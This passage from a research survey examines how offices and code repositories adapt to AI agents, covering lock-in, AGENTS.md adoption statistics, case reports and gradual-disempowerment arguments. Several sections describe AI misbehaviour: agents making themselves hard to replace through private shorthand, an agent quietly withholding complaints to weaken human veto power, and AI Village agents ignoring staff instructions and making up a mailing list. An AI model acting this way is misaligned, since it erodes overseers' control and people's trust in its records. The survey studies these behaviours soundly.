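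Leaving would take her 10 hours to set up and learn the alternative, plus 3 hours for each week she has already used the present agent, because notes, templates and corrections accumulate every week and she would have to rebuild them. After *w* weeks, leaving would take 10 + 3*w* hours.

| Weeks of use | Cost of leaving (hours) | Value of leaving (hours) | Net gain from leaving (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
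| 0 | 10 | 52 | 42 |
| 7 | 31 | 52 | 21 |
| 14 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| 20 | 70 | 52 | −18 |
| 26 | 88 | 52 | −36 |

At week 14 she breaks even, and after that she stays with the worse option because she would now lose more by leaving than she would gain. Her choice is reasonable, but the arrangement has become entrenched.

By week 20, the vendor could let the product waste another 40 minutes of her time each week, or charge her what that time is worth to her, and she would still have no reason to leave.

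In the example, the time she would need to rebuild her notes rises forever. In practice, old notes go out of date, and she would rebuild only those she still used. If the rebuilding time stopped rising at 40 hours, she would always gain by leaving. Her notes might also make the present agent better, in which case the alternative would save her less than 2 hours.

A vendor benefits when its own customers find it hard to take their history elsewhere, but also when its rivals' customers can bring theirs along. Claude Code, for example, can read rival tools' instruction files, which makes it easier for their users to switch. An employer that foresees being locked in can insist on an export feature before signing a contract.

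Brcic (2025) argues in *The Memory Wars* that an assistant's memory is the strongest form of lock-in so far. An assistant becomes more valuable to a user as it stores more about her, unlike a telephone network, which becomes more valuable as more people join. Brcic came to prefer the assistant he had used most for complex tasks. He expects the value to grow more than proportionally with the depth of the memory, but leaves measuring this to future work. It could equally grow less than proportionally, since the first ten corrections probably help an agent more than ten made much later.

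A vendor's memory can also give it power over customers it never intended to trap. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, describe a customer who contests a decision. The provider quotes its archived conversations with her, and she has no comparable record. Dorri and Zwick say this imbalance exists even when a company never abuses it. They propose reducing the harm by letting people see and delete the stored records, and through laws on data portability and erasure, but they have not tested these proposals.

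The obvious response to worries about lock-in is to make switching easier. Brcic proposes that regulators require vendors to let users move an assistant's entire memory, modeled on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR gives people a right to receive, in machine-readable form, personal data they have provided. Open formats such as AGENTS.md also make instruction files easier to move, and users can copy an agent's memory if it is kept as plain text.

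If an export feature saved the sponsorship manager two of the three hours each week adds, leaving would take 10 + *w* hours, and she would not break even until week 42. But a right to personal data may not cover a team's shared procedures or the conclusions an agent has drawn from the team's work. An exported file is also of little use if the next agent misreads it.

Even when portability lets a user leave one vendor, she may still need some agent. The sponsorship manager's exported notes would help a rival product, but working without an agent might still take her 10 + 3*w* hours, or more if her skills had faded. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) includes this kind of dependence in its classification of ways that people's dealings with agents go wrong. As agents take more initiative, people may come to rely on their judgement and lose competence at the task. A market could therefore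 have strong competition between agents even if few customers could manage without one.

### Influence as a means to other goals

An agent can pursue almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its access to files and accounts, and has people who act on its suggestions. An agent that planned ahead might therefore try to become hard to remove. For example, the events team's agent might record statuses in a shorthand that only it could interpret, so that replacing it would mean reconstructing the sheet.

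This is the most disputed of the four explanations. Theorems suggest that power is useful for most goals, but the best-known measure of power in this work averages over a range of goals an agent might have. Oberman notes that critics consider this the weak point, because the result depends on how likely each goal is, and training does not produce goals at random. He avoids the problem by fixing the person's own goal and asking how much of it she could still achieve whatever the adviser said. But he assumes that the adviser plans perfectly, and a real language model may plan much less consistently.

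*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even an agent that aims at human welfare could find it rational to leave people with authority that has no practical effect. People's power to overrule the agent interferes with whatever it is doing, and a welfare-based objective may penalise weakening that power only slightly. For example, an agent might stop passing on complaints about the venue because it judges that they waste everyone's time and expects the team to be happier without them. The argument is a mathematical derivation about an idealised agent, so it shows that this behaviour is possible but doesn't estimate how often deployed agents behave this way.

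### Telling the four explanations apart

A tracker by itself fits all four explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the conditions and see whether the behaviour changed too.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks | The agent builds trackers only where they improve results, and other agents can use them equally well | It goes on building them where they do not help |
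| Training reward | The behaviour grows during training on users' later reactions, and fades when developers remove that reward | Versions without this training do it just as often |
| Vendor's gain | The behaviour follows product settings, and the vendor withholds an export feature that would be cheap to provide | The same model does it in software whose makers gain nothing from it |
| Seeking influence | The agent accepts worse results in order to stay hard to replace | It leaves clear notes when it learns that another agent will take over |

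One experiment could test several of these explanations. Researchers would first check that a plain table and a private shorthand worked equally well for a task, then let agents keep their records in either one. They would tell some of the agents that a different agent would take over the following month.

An agent concerned only with the task should then favour the table, because its successor could read the table. If telling the agent about its successor made it use the shorthand more often, that would be evidence of influence-seeking. If the agent used the shorthand only under one company's instructions, a product decision would be the more likely cause. Testing the effect of training would require versions of the model from different stages of training, which outsiders can rarely get.

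Asking the agent for its reasons would be a poor substitute. Williams and colleagues let their models reason in a hidden scratchpad and found that training had distorted the reasoning so that it justified whatever behaviour had earned rewards.

More than one explanation can be true at once. If a vendor trained its agent to keep customers subscribed, evidence of that training reward would support both the explanation based on training and the one based on the vendor's interest. Most agents probably do gain from orderly inputs, so it is useful to ask whether that gain fully explains the reshaping in a given case.

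### From one office's tracker to society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence over society without any AI system scheming to take it. The argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
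3. If AI does more of that work, the systems need people less, and both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. A failure in one system can spread. Companies can use wealth to shape laws, for instance, and the laws can bring them more wealth.
6. If all the systems drift in this way, people may end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

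Taxation illustrates the third step. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them educated and productive. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a government funded by the profits of AI companies could also become less responsive to its citizens.

Competition can produce this result even if nobody wants it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to a faster rival that does not. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) similarly argues that institutions will come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it.

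*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a version that begins in the office. AI systems first write emails and handle administrative tasks. Later they supervise whole departments and run supply chains that no person could manage, and in the end people lack the skills to take over again. The events team is at the first stage, but the paper presents the sequence as a scenario and has no data on how often one stage leads to the next.

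Legibility is a small part of Kulveit and colleagues' account. They suggest that AI systems may favour ideas and works they can easily understand and pass on, and that laws might come to suit machines better than citizens. The events team's clipped emails are a minor example of the same pressure.

But their main argument is about replacing people, and the tracker replaced nobody. The association still needs five people to run its conference. Several other things would have to be true before society lost much of its influence because of trackers like this one.

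Many organisations would have to overlook the same kinds of things. If one office missed volunteers' worries and another missed suppliers', the errors might partly cancel out. They would be more likely to add up if most offices used the same few models, with similar tendencies.

Organisations that kept slower human practices would also have to lose out to faster competitors. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI conversations can weaken people's control over their beliefs and actions, describes how important work could drift away from what people care about if teams of people and AI expressed systematically different values from people working alone, and still won on efficiency. Such competition is strong for a bank or a software company but weak for a trade association's annual conference.

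The people whose concerns went missing would also need to have no other way of raising them. But the volunteer who disliked the bar can still phone the coordinator, complain at the annual meeting or stop volunteering.

A simulation gives some support to the idea that helping one person can harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in small grid worlds. When the assistant tried to infer and serve the user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96% of the generated settings. When the assistant instead tried to increase the user's power, the figure fell to 27%. These percentages come from artificial layouts and cannot be applied to offices, but the gap between them suggests that the harm depends heavily on the goal designers give an assistant.

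Readable work may matter more as a step towards replacing people, because written procedures make it easier to hand the whole job to an agent. The tracker could more plausibly lead to Kulveit and colleagues' third step in this way than through missing rows.

*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that making the final decision about whether to use something an AI has made does not in itself give a person control over what it does. The events team could approve its sheet every Monday without ever learning that a message was missing.

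Another objection is that governments, markets and culture keep one another in check. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between them can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their money to sway laws and public attitudes. Repairing one system may also put more strain on another. If a government supported people who had lost their jobs to AI, those people would become more dependent on a government that had less need of them. These examples show that the checks can fail, though governments did eventually regulate tobacco.

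In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that major technologies have provoked. People interpret what is happening to them and act on it. The Teamsters reform group that objected to UPS's use of drivers' records is a small example.

Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance, but they doubt it would succeed. People who hold back from using AI may lose to those who don't, and a government with AI-run police and surveillance could stop protests before they had any effect. They also propose ways to measure the loss of influence so that people could act early.

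Much of this disagreement is about timing. The reply to Jedlička is strongest if AI already does most of the work and policing. Until then, employers still need staff and governments still need taxpayers, so strikes and votes have force. His criticism is therefore a strong objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but a weaker one to treating it as a warning. The criticism would be much weaker if people noticed what they had given up only after their cooperation had stopped mattering.

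## Case reports of workplaces rebuilt for agents

Several groups have published first-hand accounts of arranging their work for agents, or of agents arranging work for themselves. These accounts can show who made an artifact, who used it and what people did differently afterwards. Most come from people who build, sell or promote agents, and none of the groups tested what would happen if the agent were removed.

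### A product written entirely by Codex

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI started building a software product on the condition that Codex, the company's coding agent, would write everything, including the tests and documentation. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the first five months.

Three engineers began the work, and the team later grew to seven. By February 2026 their repository, the shared store of the project's files and their history, contained about a million lines of code. Engineers and agents had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or proposed changes, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. No second team built the product by hand to test that estimate, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in it because it sells Codex.

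Lopopolo blames the slow early progress on the agent's surroundings more than on the model. When Codex failed at something, the engineers asked what it lacked and how to make that "both legible and enforceable for the agent", then had Codex add it to the repository instead of writing it themselves.

The team first put all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md file. The file took up context that the task needed, and Codex missed important rules or followed the wrong ones. People stopped maintaining it, and Codex couldn't tell which rules still applied. The team then cut the file to about 100 lines and made it a table of contents for a folder of documents. The folder holds product specifications, records of design decisions, plans with progress logs, and quality grades for each part of the product. Automated checks test whether the documents are current and linked to one another. Another agent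 regularly looks for descriptions that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

Lopopolo writes that information Codex can't bring into its context during a run "effectively doesn't exist" for it. A decision the engineers reach in a chat thread therefore doesn't affect Codex's work until someone puts it in the repository, and over time the team moved more and more of its knowledge there. Lopopolo compares the agent to a new employee who joins three months after the discussion, which is a fair comparison except that a new employee could ask the people who were there.

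This is clear evidence of the second link, in which people adapt to the artifacts. The engineers recorded conversations they might otherwise have left in chat, and divided large goals into small blocks. They also gave the code a rigid structure, which Lopopolo says teams usually put off until they have hundreds of engineers. They spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they wrote their standards down as rules and set background agents to enforce them.

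The agent's needs also affected technical decisions, which is the fourth link. The team favoured well-established tools because Codex handled them more reliably. In some cases it had Codex rewrite part of a public library, because that took less effort than working around code the agent couldn't easily inspect. The engineers also accepted code that didn't suit their taste, provided it was correct, maintainable and readable by later runs of the agent. But they knew why they were making these choices and could weigh the drawbacks. The events team couldn't weigh the loss of the volunteer's message about the bar, because nobody knew it was missing.

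The account has no evidence on whether the engineers depend on Codex. The repository started out empty, so there is no earlier performance to compare with, and nobody tested how the team would do without Codex. The engineers might struggle to maintain by hand a million lines that none of them wrote, but they have unusually thorough plain-text documentation, which another coding agent could probably use. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the design will stay over several years, and warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment.

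The engineers started the change themselves. Even the first AGENTS.md was written by Codex because they had chosen to have it write everything. Their reasons fit the simplest of the four explanations, that orderly inputs make the agent's task easier. A commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, described the account as very interesting but cautioned that such set-ups "can only go so far" in making developers' experience explicit. Scott would have called the experience that they cannot make explicit *mētis*.

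### Research teams and their files

Scientists have made similar changes on a smaller scale. For *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) interviewed four members of a team that works with large biological datasets and observed five working sessions between March and June 2026. The team moved from ad hoc use of AI to a custom agent workflow with shared repositories of background material, written specifications and structured rounds of questions. The scientists initiated the change to make the agents more consistent, and the new habits also helped them understand one another. The case shows the first two links, and as far as the evidence goes, the adaptation was ordinary help.

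Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue that shared files are not enough to coordinate a team. A goal can stay in the repository after it has stopped mattering, and an agent may keep acting on it. OpenAI's automated checks can find a document that no longer matches the code, but they would have more trouble finding a plan that everyone has quietly lost interest in. The researchers present their cases, including their own repository-based workspace, as illustrations. They have not yet tested the framework they draw from these cases.

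*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) describes ten months of a physician's work with an agent that kept its memory between sessions. From May to December, the number of files in the agent's memory rose from 502 to 1,627. Manuscript files rose from 39 to 132, and operations documents from 41 to 7,348. These counts include drafts and generated files, so they don't measure how much effort went into administration. Alzahrani designed, used and evaluated the system. The counts show only that the files exist. The study has no baseline from before the agent, so it can't show whether the agent saved any time.

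### What agents built in the AI Village

In all these cases, people set out to arrange their work for an agent. The AI Village better shows what agents make when nobody asks. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, has run it since April 2025. Agents based on models from several companies each have their own computer, email and online accounts, and they share a group chat. The staff usually give the agents a new goal each week. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the staff then send only about one to four more messages during the week.

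The software encourages each agent to write notes to its memory after every 40 actions, but the agents came up with most of the spreadsheets and protocols themselves. In August 2025, in a week when the agents could do as they liked, OpenAI's o3 spent days searching for a spreadsheet called the "Environment Matrix". The staff replied that it had never existed. According to AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, o3 then created a "reconstructed" version for the other agents to fill in from memory. (A Claude model writes these weekly summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors.) The following week's goal was to hold debates, but the agents catalogued supposed software bugs instead, even though a staff member repeatedly told them to debate. AI Digest reports that 48% of the bugs could not be reproduced.

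Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that o3 and GPT-5 neglected their goals for weeks in favour of spreadsheets. The later GPT-5.2 had not done so, but agents in 2026 still produced a lot of paperwork. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer, describes guides for newcomers that no agent shows to newcomers, and lists of lessons that the agents later relearn.

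During a charity fundraiser in April 2026, the agents published a tracker of donations. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) also announced a "machine-readable state packet", a file that other AI agents could read. Kozobarich says the agents put more effort into ways to verify the campaign than into reaching donors, partly because they had rules against contacting strangers. They raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the fall mainly to weaker interest from human viewers, and notes that the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs.

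People were more involved in a park clean-up in February 2026. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* lists what the agents built for it, including a volunteer registration system, templates for collecting evidence, safety protocols and monitoring workflows. The agents' formal requests for human helpers got no response. Thirteen people did sign up, and they made their own arrangements on a discussion page in the agents' repository. One of them joked there that the robots still had to figure out the plan, which was for everyone to come on Saturday at noon.

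The agents' documents also gave the wrong address for one of the parks and would have sent volunteers to another park three miles away. An agent noticed the mistake before the event, and the others corrected it in dozens of files.

The Village record doesn't show anyone changing how they work to suit these artifacts. The closest case is the volunteers using the agents' repository to make their plans. At an earlier event, a story reading in a San Francisco park in June 2025, visitors filled in the agents' sign-up form, but they would have done the same for a human organiser. The Village therefore provides many examples of the first link but very little evidence on the other three.

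This is only weak evidence that people wouldn't adapt. Nobody in the Village has an agent for a colleague. AI Digest closed the group chat to the public in August 2025, and agents now need approval before they contact anyone. An employee can't ignore an awkward form the way a volunteer can if their manager runs the weekly meeting from it.

The Village offers more evidence about why agents build such things. Its agents kept building them after the spreadsheets didn't help, which suggests that they weren't only trying to make their tasks easier. Vendor lock-in is also an unlikely motive, since AI Digest is not selling an agent to anyone. The paperwork didn't make o3 hard to remove either, as the staff eventually retired it for spreading false information. The models may have acquired the habit in training. Kozobarich suggests that agents with open-ended goals have no reliable sign that they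 have finished, so they produce documents that look like progress. OpenAI's models seemed especially prone to this, but Tekofsky points out that the Village ran only one copy of each model, and a copy's behaviour may reflect the memories it happened to build up.

False entries could be very hard to correct. While preparing the story reading, o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people that it had made up. Another agent took this as an instruction and created an empty file with that name. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* says all four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them it had never existed. Meanwhile, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the real sign-up form had eight responses that no agent had checked. In an office that relied on its agents' records, an employee who knew an entry was wrong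 might have similar trouble getting it corrected.

### Personal agents at Edge Esmeralda

People adapted much more readily when the agents were their own. Edge Esmeralda is a month-long gathering in Northern California where several hundred people live together and attend talks and workshops. In June 2026 its organisers offered participants personal agents that could read the calendar, reserve places at events and look for people their users might like to meet. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, written by one of the partners in the experiment, reports 239 agents.

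The agents needed information about their users, but people gave only limited answers to the set-up questions. The organisers therefore encouraged them to ask their usual chatbot for a written account of what it knew about them, which they could edit and give to the new agent. On their own initiative, about twenty people also wrote policies for how their agents should negotiate with other agents. Both are examples of the second link. One participant said he was addicted to being able to "just ask the bot, don't read the docs". He may have learned less about the village than he would have by reading, but nobody tested this.

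The agents also affected whom people met. The matching system identified 9,688 possible connections and showed people 572 of them, or about 6%. In 147 cases the people started chatting. Participants had asked for introductions, so this influence was largely intended. But they had not seen the other 94%, so they could not judge whether the agents had chosen well. Cosmos Institute warns that such a system could shape a community's social life and says people need ways to inspect it. The gathering wasn't a workplace, and many participants were technologists who enjoy trying new tools, so office workers might put in much less effort.

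### Vendors' advice to restructure for agents

In an article on how businesses will change, Microsoft recommends that whole companies adapt their work to agents by "restructuring systems and data so they're optimized for agent use, rather than human". It also says managers in every department should define what good work looks like and measure the agents against it.

A second Microsoft article divides the job into three layers:

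- **Interfaces** should serve both people and agents, since people will still need somewhere to review the work.
- **Business logic**, such as how a company closes its accounts or who takes over a difficult case, should become skills that an agent can run.
- **Data** should be prepared as it enters the system, so that an agent doesn't have to work out its structure again for every question.

The advice about data is sensible for the same reason that the events team's agent worked better from sixty rows than from two thousand emails. But Microsoft has a commercial interest. In the second article, it promotes its own agent product, Copilot Cowork, and argues that companies shouldn't spend time building software they could buy. A company that turned its procedures into skills inside Microsoft's products might find them hard to move, and Microsoft doesn't discuss how the company would do so.

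The article's main example is a finance manager at Microsoft who asked the Copilot assistant to summarise some raw data. The first version covered the whole year, so the manager asked for fiscal quarters, and Copilot added a column that assigned each row to a quarter. This is the first link, made at a user's request, but the example doesn't show anyone reorganising their work around the new column. In the guidance as a whole, Microsoft is trying to start the change as the vendor, and its advice is evidence of what it wants customers to do rather than of what they have done.

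Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for consultancies or AI companies, give similar advice in *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations*. They urge companies to turn manual processes into agent workflows under human supervision, and use a small tourism business as their test case. They acknowledge that much of the important knowledge in a business is in daily practice and conversation and rarely gets written down, and they want engineers to work continually with the people who have it.

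A written rule for difficult cases might leave out complaints that an experienced clerk would have passed on, as the events team's tracker left out the volunteer's message. That would be the fourth link, but neither Microsoft nor Bandara and colleagues report a case of it.

### How common this is, and what would have happened otherwise

People tend to write up projects that succeeded or that failed in an entertaining way. A team whose agent managed well with an ordinary README has little reason to publish, and neither does an office that deleted its tracker after a week. The number of published accounts is therefore almost useless for estimating how often people rebuild their work for agents. Alzahrani notes that designing, using and evaluating the same system can favour visible successes. This applies equally to OpenAI's engineers and the organisers of Edge Esmeralda. Statistics on public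 repositories, or Anthropic's studies of its own staff and customers, are better suited to estimating how common the practice is.

Researchers could at least measure how often agents in the Village built a tracker that nobody had requested, and how often anyone opened it again. AI Digest has given researchers access to its full transcripts and a dated list of software changes, so they can separate those changes from changes in the agents' behaviour. The results would still only cover agents that had a new goal each week and no human colleagues.

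The accounts also lack a comparison with what people would have done without agents. OpenAI's team more than doubled, and a growing team often has to write more down anyway. Lopopolo claimed a tenfold saving by comparing a real project with an imagined one. The biologists might have understood one another better after any serious effort to write out their plans, even if no agent had read them. At Edge Esmeralda, two people discovered through their agents that they shared a very unusual hobby, but they might have found that out by themselves in a month of communal meals. The organisers would have needed a similar group without agents to learn how many of the 147 conversations the agents had added.

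## What software repositories record about files written for agents

Software projects usually keep their instruction files in the same repository as their code. Researchers can count the projects that have such files, read the rules in them, and use the version history to see when each rule was added or removed. These records are the strongest evidence on the first of the four links, in which an artifact appears. Unlike case reports, they include projects whose members never thought the files worth writing about, but they contain little about those members' daily work.

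### A census of popular projects

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined popular projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, as they stood on 16 October 2026. Each project had at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks that are a rough sign of popularity), had changed within the past 90 days, and used one of thirteen programming languages. The census excluded archived projects and copies of other projects. GitHub's search returned 22,854 qualifying projects.

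Zarzycki checked the top folder of each repository for a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. When a repository had both, the census counted them as one instruction set, so a file that only pointed to the other did not add to the total.

In the census, 6,006 repositories (26.3%) contained instructions. The share rose with popularity, from 23.2% of projects with fewer than 5,000 stars to 59.6% of the 89 projects with at least 100,000. It also varied by programming language, from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript. Including other formats, such as GitHub Copilot's instruction file, raised the overall share only to 29.1%.

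Most of these files are very new:

| Period | Projects adopting | Started with CLAUDE.md | Started with AGENTS.md | Running share of all 22,854 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–August 2025 | 536 | 73.7% | 23.9% | 2% |
| September–December 2025 | 759 | 36.8% | 54.2% | 6% |
| January–April 2026 | 2,178 | 35.9% | 48.3% | 15% |
| May–16 October 2026 | 2,532 | 17.1% | 60.0% | 26% |

The remaining projects added both files at once. The early shares may be slightly too low, because the dates come only from files that still existed in October 2026. The pace of adoption may have peaked, since about 545 projects a month added files in early 2026 and about 460 a month afterwards.

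Projects about language models, generative AI or agents made up 27.9% of the adopters but 13.3% of similar projects without the files. The practice is therefore more common among people who already work on AI, so the 26.3% figure probably doesn't represent software teams in general.

### Why earlier counts differ

The first studies counted files without estimating what share of projects had them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues, 2025) found CLAUDE.md files in 806 repositories by mid-June 2025, about four months after Claude Code's release. *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2025) found them in 4,724 repositories by the end of August.

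Later studies did estimate shares, but they searched different kinds of projects. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) examined established projects that began before 2024 and counted any file that configures a coding agent. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) extended that work a few months later. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sampled projects where agents had already proposed changes.

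| Study | Date | Projects searched | Share with files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 2025 | 8,370 to which agents had contributed | 23% |
| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | October 2025 | 10,000 popular and mature | 5% |
| Galster and colleagues | February 2026 | 32,564 established | 9% |
| *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* | May 2026 | 36,710 established | about 13% |
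| Zarzycki | October 2026 | 22,854 popular and active | 26% |
| Shanto and colleagues | November 2026 | 1,000 to which agents had contributed | 58% |

The two studies of established projects give the fairest comparison over time, and they suggest that the share of projects with files written for agents has grown steadily. The studies of projects that already had contributions from agents naturally found higher shares.

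Agents probably read most of the configuration files that Galster and colleagues found in 2,853 projects. A file's presence does not prove that anyone uses an agent, but the histories of 72.1% of these projects contained changes credited to an AI tool, and many changes made with AI tools carry no credit.

### Settling on AGENTS.md

In Zarzycki's census, 2,388 projects had both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. In 1,540 of them, CLAUDE.md just pointed the agent to AGENTS.md, and in 182, AGENTS.md pointed it to CLAUDE.md. Another 598 kept separate content in each file.

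Galster and colleagues had seen this pattern in February and concluded that developers were driving it more than vendors. Claude Code was the most common tool in their sample but could not yet read AGENTS.md, so developers wrote a CLAUDE.md file that pointed to AGENTS.md. Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md on 18 September 2026. In the 29 days before that, 60.8% of new adopters started with AGENTS.md, and in the next 29 days 68.6% did, which fits the existing trend. Vendors still played a large part, since OpenAI introduced the format and the makers of Copilot and Cursor supported it early.

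A single file makes it easier to change agents, and it also spares developers from keeping two files consistent. Dawarich, a program that records where its user has been, has an AGENTS.md with instructions to check the code's formatting with Prettier and a CLAUDE.md with instructions to use Biome instead. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from projects with agent files in several formats, and judged that 16.1% would lead agents to behave differently. They found no outright contradictions. Half the pairs applied to different parts of a project, so some of the differences may have been deliberate.

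### What the files contain, and whom they address

Zarzycki used language models to divide the files into 341,852 statements and classify them. The median instruction set has 818 words, and 98.2% of sets contain at least one rule. The most common subjects are code conventions, how to build the software, and how the agent should go about its work. About half of the projects tell the agent to verify its work before declaring it finished.

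Nearly all the instructions address an unnamed agent. Only 8.3% of the repositories have instructions that address human contributors, which means that few projects openly use these files to tell people how to work.

People may still have changed their habits, but the files alone don't show whether they did. For example, 27.2% of files with rules about how to describe a proposed change require a test plan. Some projects may have copied that rule from a guide their members had followed for years, while others may have introduced it for the agent and then begun to follow it themselves.

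Using models to classify directives, which range from strict rules to permissions, Zarzycki found that 74.0% had no reason attached. Only 10.8% of repositories mention an incident or other evidence behind a rule. An agent can follow an unexplained rule well enough, but a person who later wonders whether the project still needs it has little information to decide with. The repository's history will usually show who wrote the rule, so they could ask the author. Shanto and colleagues found a section on owners or contacts in only 25.6% of AGENTS.md files and 17.9% of CLAUDE.md files.

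Rules about the instruction files themselves also appear in 52.7% of projects when the models classify rules by what they govern, and in 44.3% when they classify them by subject. Such a rule might tell the agent to update the file whenever it changes the build commands. If the agent complies, it takes over some of the upkeep of its own instructions, and people have less reason to read them.

These percentages are approximate. Zarzycki classified 60 statements before seeing the models' answers. Zarzycki and the models agreed on whether a statement was a rule or a description in 82–83% of cases, but on its broad subject in only 43–50%.

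### Who wrote the text

Some agents mark the commits (saved changes) they make, usually with a line that names the agent as a co-author. Zarzycki found that 17.7% of instruction sets began in a marked commit. Of all 106,279 commits that touched the files, including those that created them, 24.5% were marked. After creation, 36.4% of instruction sets had at least one marked edit.

The makers of software tools can also shape a file's contents. In 15.8% of sets, the text matched the output of a command that drafts an instruction file automatically. Another 93 sets contained a block that other software had inserted. In 44 of these, Next.js, a framework for building websites, had inserted a warning that the framework might differ from what the model had learned in training.

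These signs prove little about any single file, because agents follow different rules about marking their work. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined the built-in instructions that coding agents send to their models. An instruction to add a co-author line appeared in 492 of 493 captures from Claude Code and in none from three other agents. Among the projects with a recent AI-marked commit, 88.0% had one from Claude. An instruction file that Codex wrote entirely might have no mark.

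Of the repositories with rules about commit messages, 7.5% prohibit crediting an AI and about half as many require it. For descriptions of proposed changes, more projects require disclosure of AI use than prohibit it.

Even an accurate mark applies to a whole commit and may not show who wrote the text. A developer might dictate every rule and let Claude commit the file, or paste in an agent's draft and commit it under her own name. Later edits, which 81.8% of instruction sets had, make authorship even harder to trace. The opening line of an automatic draft can remain long after people have replaced everything below it.

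The marks show that agents often help write their own instructions, but not that agents initiate the writing, since a person may have typed the command that produced the draft.

### Files that mostly grow

Developers add much more to these files than they remove. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 commits made after the files were created and found that 66 added instructions, while at most 19 deleted any. Shanto and colleagues sorted section headings into 16 topics, and additions outnumbered deletions in every topic. For instructions on building and installing the software, developers added 959 headings and deleted 239.

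Estimates of how often people edit these files depend on which records a study uses. Shanto and colleagues found that 40.4% of files had only one recorded change, and that the typical file had a single editor. But they counted only changes in a dataset of agents' proposals, whereas Zarzycki followed each file's full history. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found in October 2025 that half of the AGENTS.md files had never changed, but the format was only a few months old at the time.

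Failures seem to prompt some of the additions. In Shanto and colleagues' data, 48.2% of updates to Copilot's instruction files came within two weeks of an agent's proposal that had failed or needed heavy review. This matches Anthropic's advice to add a line when Claude repeats a mistake. Developers get no similar prompt to remove a line, because a rule the project no longer needs rarely causes a visible failure.

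*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked individual instructions from one version of a file to the next. The study took its list of repositories from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues and covered 247,694 instructions in 1,867 of those repositories. A program paired each instruction with the same or similar wording in the next version. In a check against 50 hand-labelled changes, the program made no false matches and found 93% of the true ones.

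On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled, peaking at 226% above the first version. Files with very large growth raise that average, and the median file grew by only about 19%. Of the repositories with several versions, 26.6% ended with fewer instructions than they started with. The median file had 39 instructions at the end of its recorded history.

Rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions, accounted for 67.2% of all instruction disappearances. In 52 files with long enough histories, the median file lost 73.1% of its instructions in its first rewrite. It then grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before. Developers mentioned in only 5.0% of the rewrites' summary lines that the file had grown too long or needed trimming.

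### How the growth model works

Nobody weighs each instruction separately in a rewrite, so Chakrabarti analysed the remaining 40,355 deletions on their own. The chance that someone deletes an instruction falls quickly with each commit to the file. In the fitted model, a new instruction has about a 5.8% chance of deletion at the next commit, 3.0% at the fourth and 0.8% at the tenth. An instruction that lasts through its first few commits will therefore probably stay until a rewrite. Developers would never individually delete an estimated 74.5% of instructions.

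This gives a simple formula for the size of a file:

expected size ≈ A × S × t

Here A is the number of instructions added per commit, S is the share never deleted, and t is the number of commits. If developers add 10 instructions per commit and S is 0.745, each commit adds 7.45 instructions that are never deleted, so the file keeps growing at that rate.

If every instruction had a 3% chance of deletion at each commit, regardless of its age, a bigger file would lose more instructions each time. A file that gained ten instructions per commit would stop growing at about 333, because developers would also be deleting about ten per commit.

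| Commits | Deletion grows rarer with age (A × S × t) | Constant 3% chance of deletion |
|---|---|---|
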